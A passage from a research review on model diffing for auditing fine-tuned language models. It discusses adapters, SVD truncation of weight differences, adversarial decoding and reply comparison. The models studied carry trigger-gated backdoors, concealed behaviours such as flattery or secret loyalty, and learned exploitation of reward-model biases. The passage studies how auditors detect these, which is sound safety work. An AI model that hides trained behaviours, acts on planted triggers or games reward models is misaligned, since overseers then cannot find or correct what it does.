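| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter is accurate on the kind of change it was trained for and nearly useless on the other. Guessing the topic from the Qwen models' replies to 20 ordinary questions that omitted the code phrase scored only 1.38.

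The topic adapter generalised in other ways. It was trained only on models with rank-1 LoRA changes, but it also worked on higher ranks. On models with all weights fine-tuned, it worked well for Gemma and less well for Qwen. It still scored 4.66 and 4.58 on Qwen models whose trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

However, it failed to identify the triggers. Goel and colleagues retrained adapters to report the three digits, but the adapters got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. Random guessing would average half a correct answer in those 500 attempts, so the adapters did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than naming the topic, because the adapter has to work backwards through whatever mechanism checks for the trigger instead of just setting off some form of the behaviour.

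This also suggests that the adapter may succeed by bypassing the trigger check and making the model talk about the topic it was fine-tuned to discuss, even if the model has no general ability to describe how it has changed. That would explain why the adapter still worked on new triggers and why an adapter trained on topics could not report headlines. The result would still be useful to an auditor who suspects this kind of hidden behaviour. But auditors rarely know what kind of change to look for, and they would have to make thousands of labelled models for each possibility. Running the Activation Difference Lens on the same 100 models would help show how much of the adapter's success requires training on labelled models.

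### Keeping only the largest part of the weight change

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to hide what it has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing whether auditors can find hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery of the user or a secret political loyalty, and was given extra training not to disclose it.

Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML workshop paper, tried to remove the concealment by simplifying the weight change. Singular value decomposition writes the change in each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size:

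ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The method is to keep only the first term for every matrix, add it to the base model's weights, and question the resulting model. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post that describes the method in more detail, examines how much of the change this discards. It uses the stable rank, which is the sum of all the σᵢ² divided by σ₁². For one of the document-trained models, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first term held at least half of the total squared change in those matrices.

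One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When invited to confess a quirk, the full model wrote about excessive hedging. The truncated model wrote that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and that a user could test this by presenting different personas.

In the systematic test, the truncated models answered 15 prompts of this kind, and GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. The audit succeeded if any of the ten was correct. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, which is close to what auditors achieve without the method.

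The post suggests that the first term contains the behaviour and the smaller terms contain the concealment, but says that this is unverified. Concealment may instead be more fragile than the behaviour, so that any reduction of the weight change would break it. One could test this by scaling all of ΔW down to the size of its first term. If the resulting model confessed as readily as the model with only the first term, the confessions would not depend on the first term's direction in particular.

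A simpler explanation for the difference between the two groups is that the document-trained models already confessed more often before the concealment training, 59% of the time compared with 10.5% for the others. Their training documents state the behaviour in words, while the example conversations used to train the others only show it. If truncation only undoes the concealment, it can't make a model describe a behaviour it couldn't describe before.

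The method also depends on the change being simple. The post reports a test on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of a reward model, the model that scores replies during reinforcement learning. With one term, the agent identified none of the biases. With two or three terms, it identified three biases, but it suspected that reward models were involved only with three terms. All the AuditBench models used LoRA, which tends to add a few strong new directions to the weights. Full fine-tuning spreads the change more evenly, so the first term might contain very little of it.

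The leading directions may also be useful for monitoring. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that one can detect almost perfectly when a model is using a planted backdoor by checking how closely its activations align with the top singular vectors of the weight difference. The method needs the weights from before the backdoor was added, but no examples of the trigger.

### Comparing only the outputs

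Naphade and colleagues also tested *adversarial decoding*, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities and ignores their weights and activations. It amplifies the differences while the model writes. One simple way to do this is to score each token t by

P′(t) × (P′(t) / P(t))ᵅ,

where P′ is the fine-tuned model's probability, P is the reference model's, and α sets the strength. Suppose a revealing word has a probability of 0.001 in the fine-tuned model and 0.00001 in the reference, while an ordinary word has 0.5 in both. Normal sampling would almost never produce the revealing word. With α = 2, its score is 0.001 × 100² = 10, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary word.

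On AuditBench, adversarial decoding matched truncation. It also worked without the original model, using a reference instructed to behave safely. So in the setting where truncation does best, an auditor could have done as well without access to the weights.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information, only the text of the replies. It compares two ways of finding systematic differences between two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and the method groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other runs the replies through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the latents that fire more often on one model's text.

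The resulting claims were tested on 500 new prompts to measure how often each claim applied and, when it applied, how often it picked the right model. The two approaches did about equally well, but the simpler one produced more general descriptions. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler approach reported that one version uses tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

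The sparse autoencoder used the activations of a separate reader model processing the compared models' text, not the activations of the compared models themselves. The result therefore shows only that a language model is about as good as a sparse autoencoder at analysing text. It doesn't test whether dictionaries trained on a model's own activations, or methods like the Activation Difference Lens, can find things that the text doesn't show.

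### What does internal access add?

Two models that assign the same probabilities after every possible input behave identically, even if their internals differ. But nobody can test every input, so internal access is useful because it can narrow the search for inputs on which the models behave differently.

Goel and colleagues' hidden topics show how large that advantage can be. An auditor who knew the form of the code phrase but not its three digits would have a 5% chance of guessing the code in 50 random attempts. An auditor who did not know there was a code would be very unlikely to find it. The adapter revealed the topic without the code. Similarly, the lens could reveal what a model had learned even when applied to unrelated text.

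Kempf and colleagues tested two methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption. Both detected shorter and less detailed replies, which were a real side effect of the fine-tuning but not its purpose. The assumption never appeared in the replies to the test prompts, and few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this. In their other test case, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice even though it appeared for only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%).

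*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a similar failure with agents that choose their own prompts. These agents did better than agents that examined only one model when the change was subtle, but they missed the behaviour that one model had been trained to keep secret. The post attributes this miss to the model rather than the agents. If the training had not properly instilled the behaviour, an internal method that reported it would be describing the training data more than what the model does. Internal evidence therefore needs checking against outputs, for instance by finding a prompt that produces the suspected behaviour without steering.

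The advantage of internal access is less certain than the experiments with the lens and the adapter suggest, because those experiments compared the two methods with agents and questions that used only sampled text. Adversarial decoding also uses probabilities, which can reveal words that a model almost never writes. A fairer comparison would test adversarial decoding on the same models as the lens and the adapter, and include behaviours that appear only after a trigger and behaviours learned through integrated training. Outsiders usually have to study commercial models without the weights, which every internal method in this section requires. Kempf and colleagues were able to compare the two Gemini versions this way.
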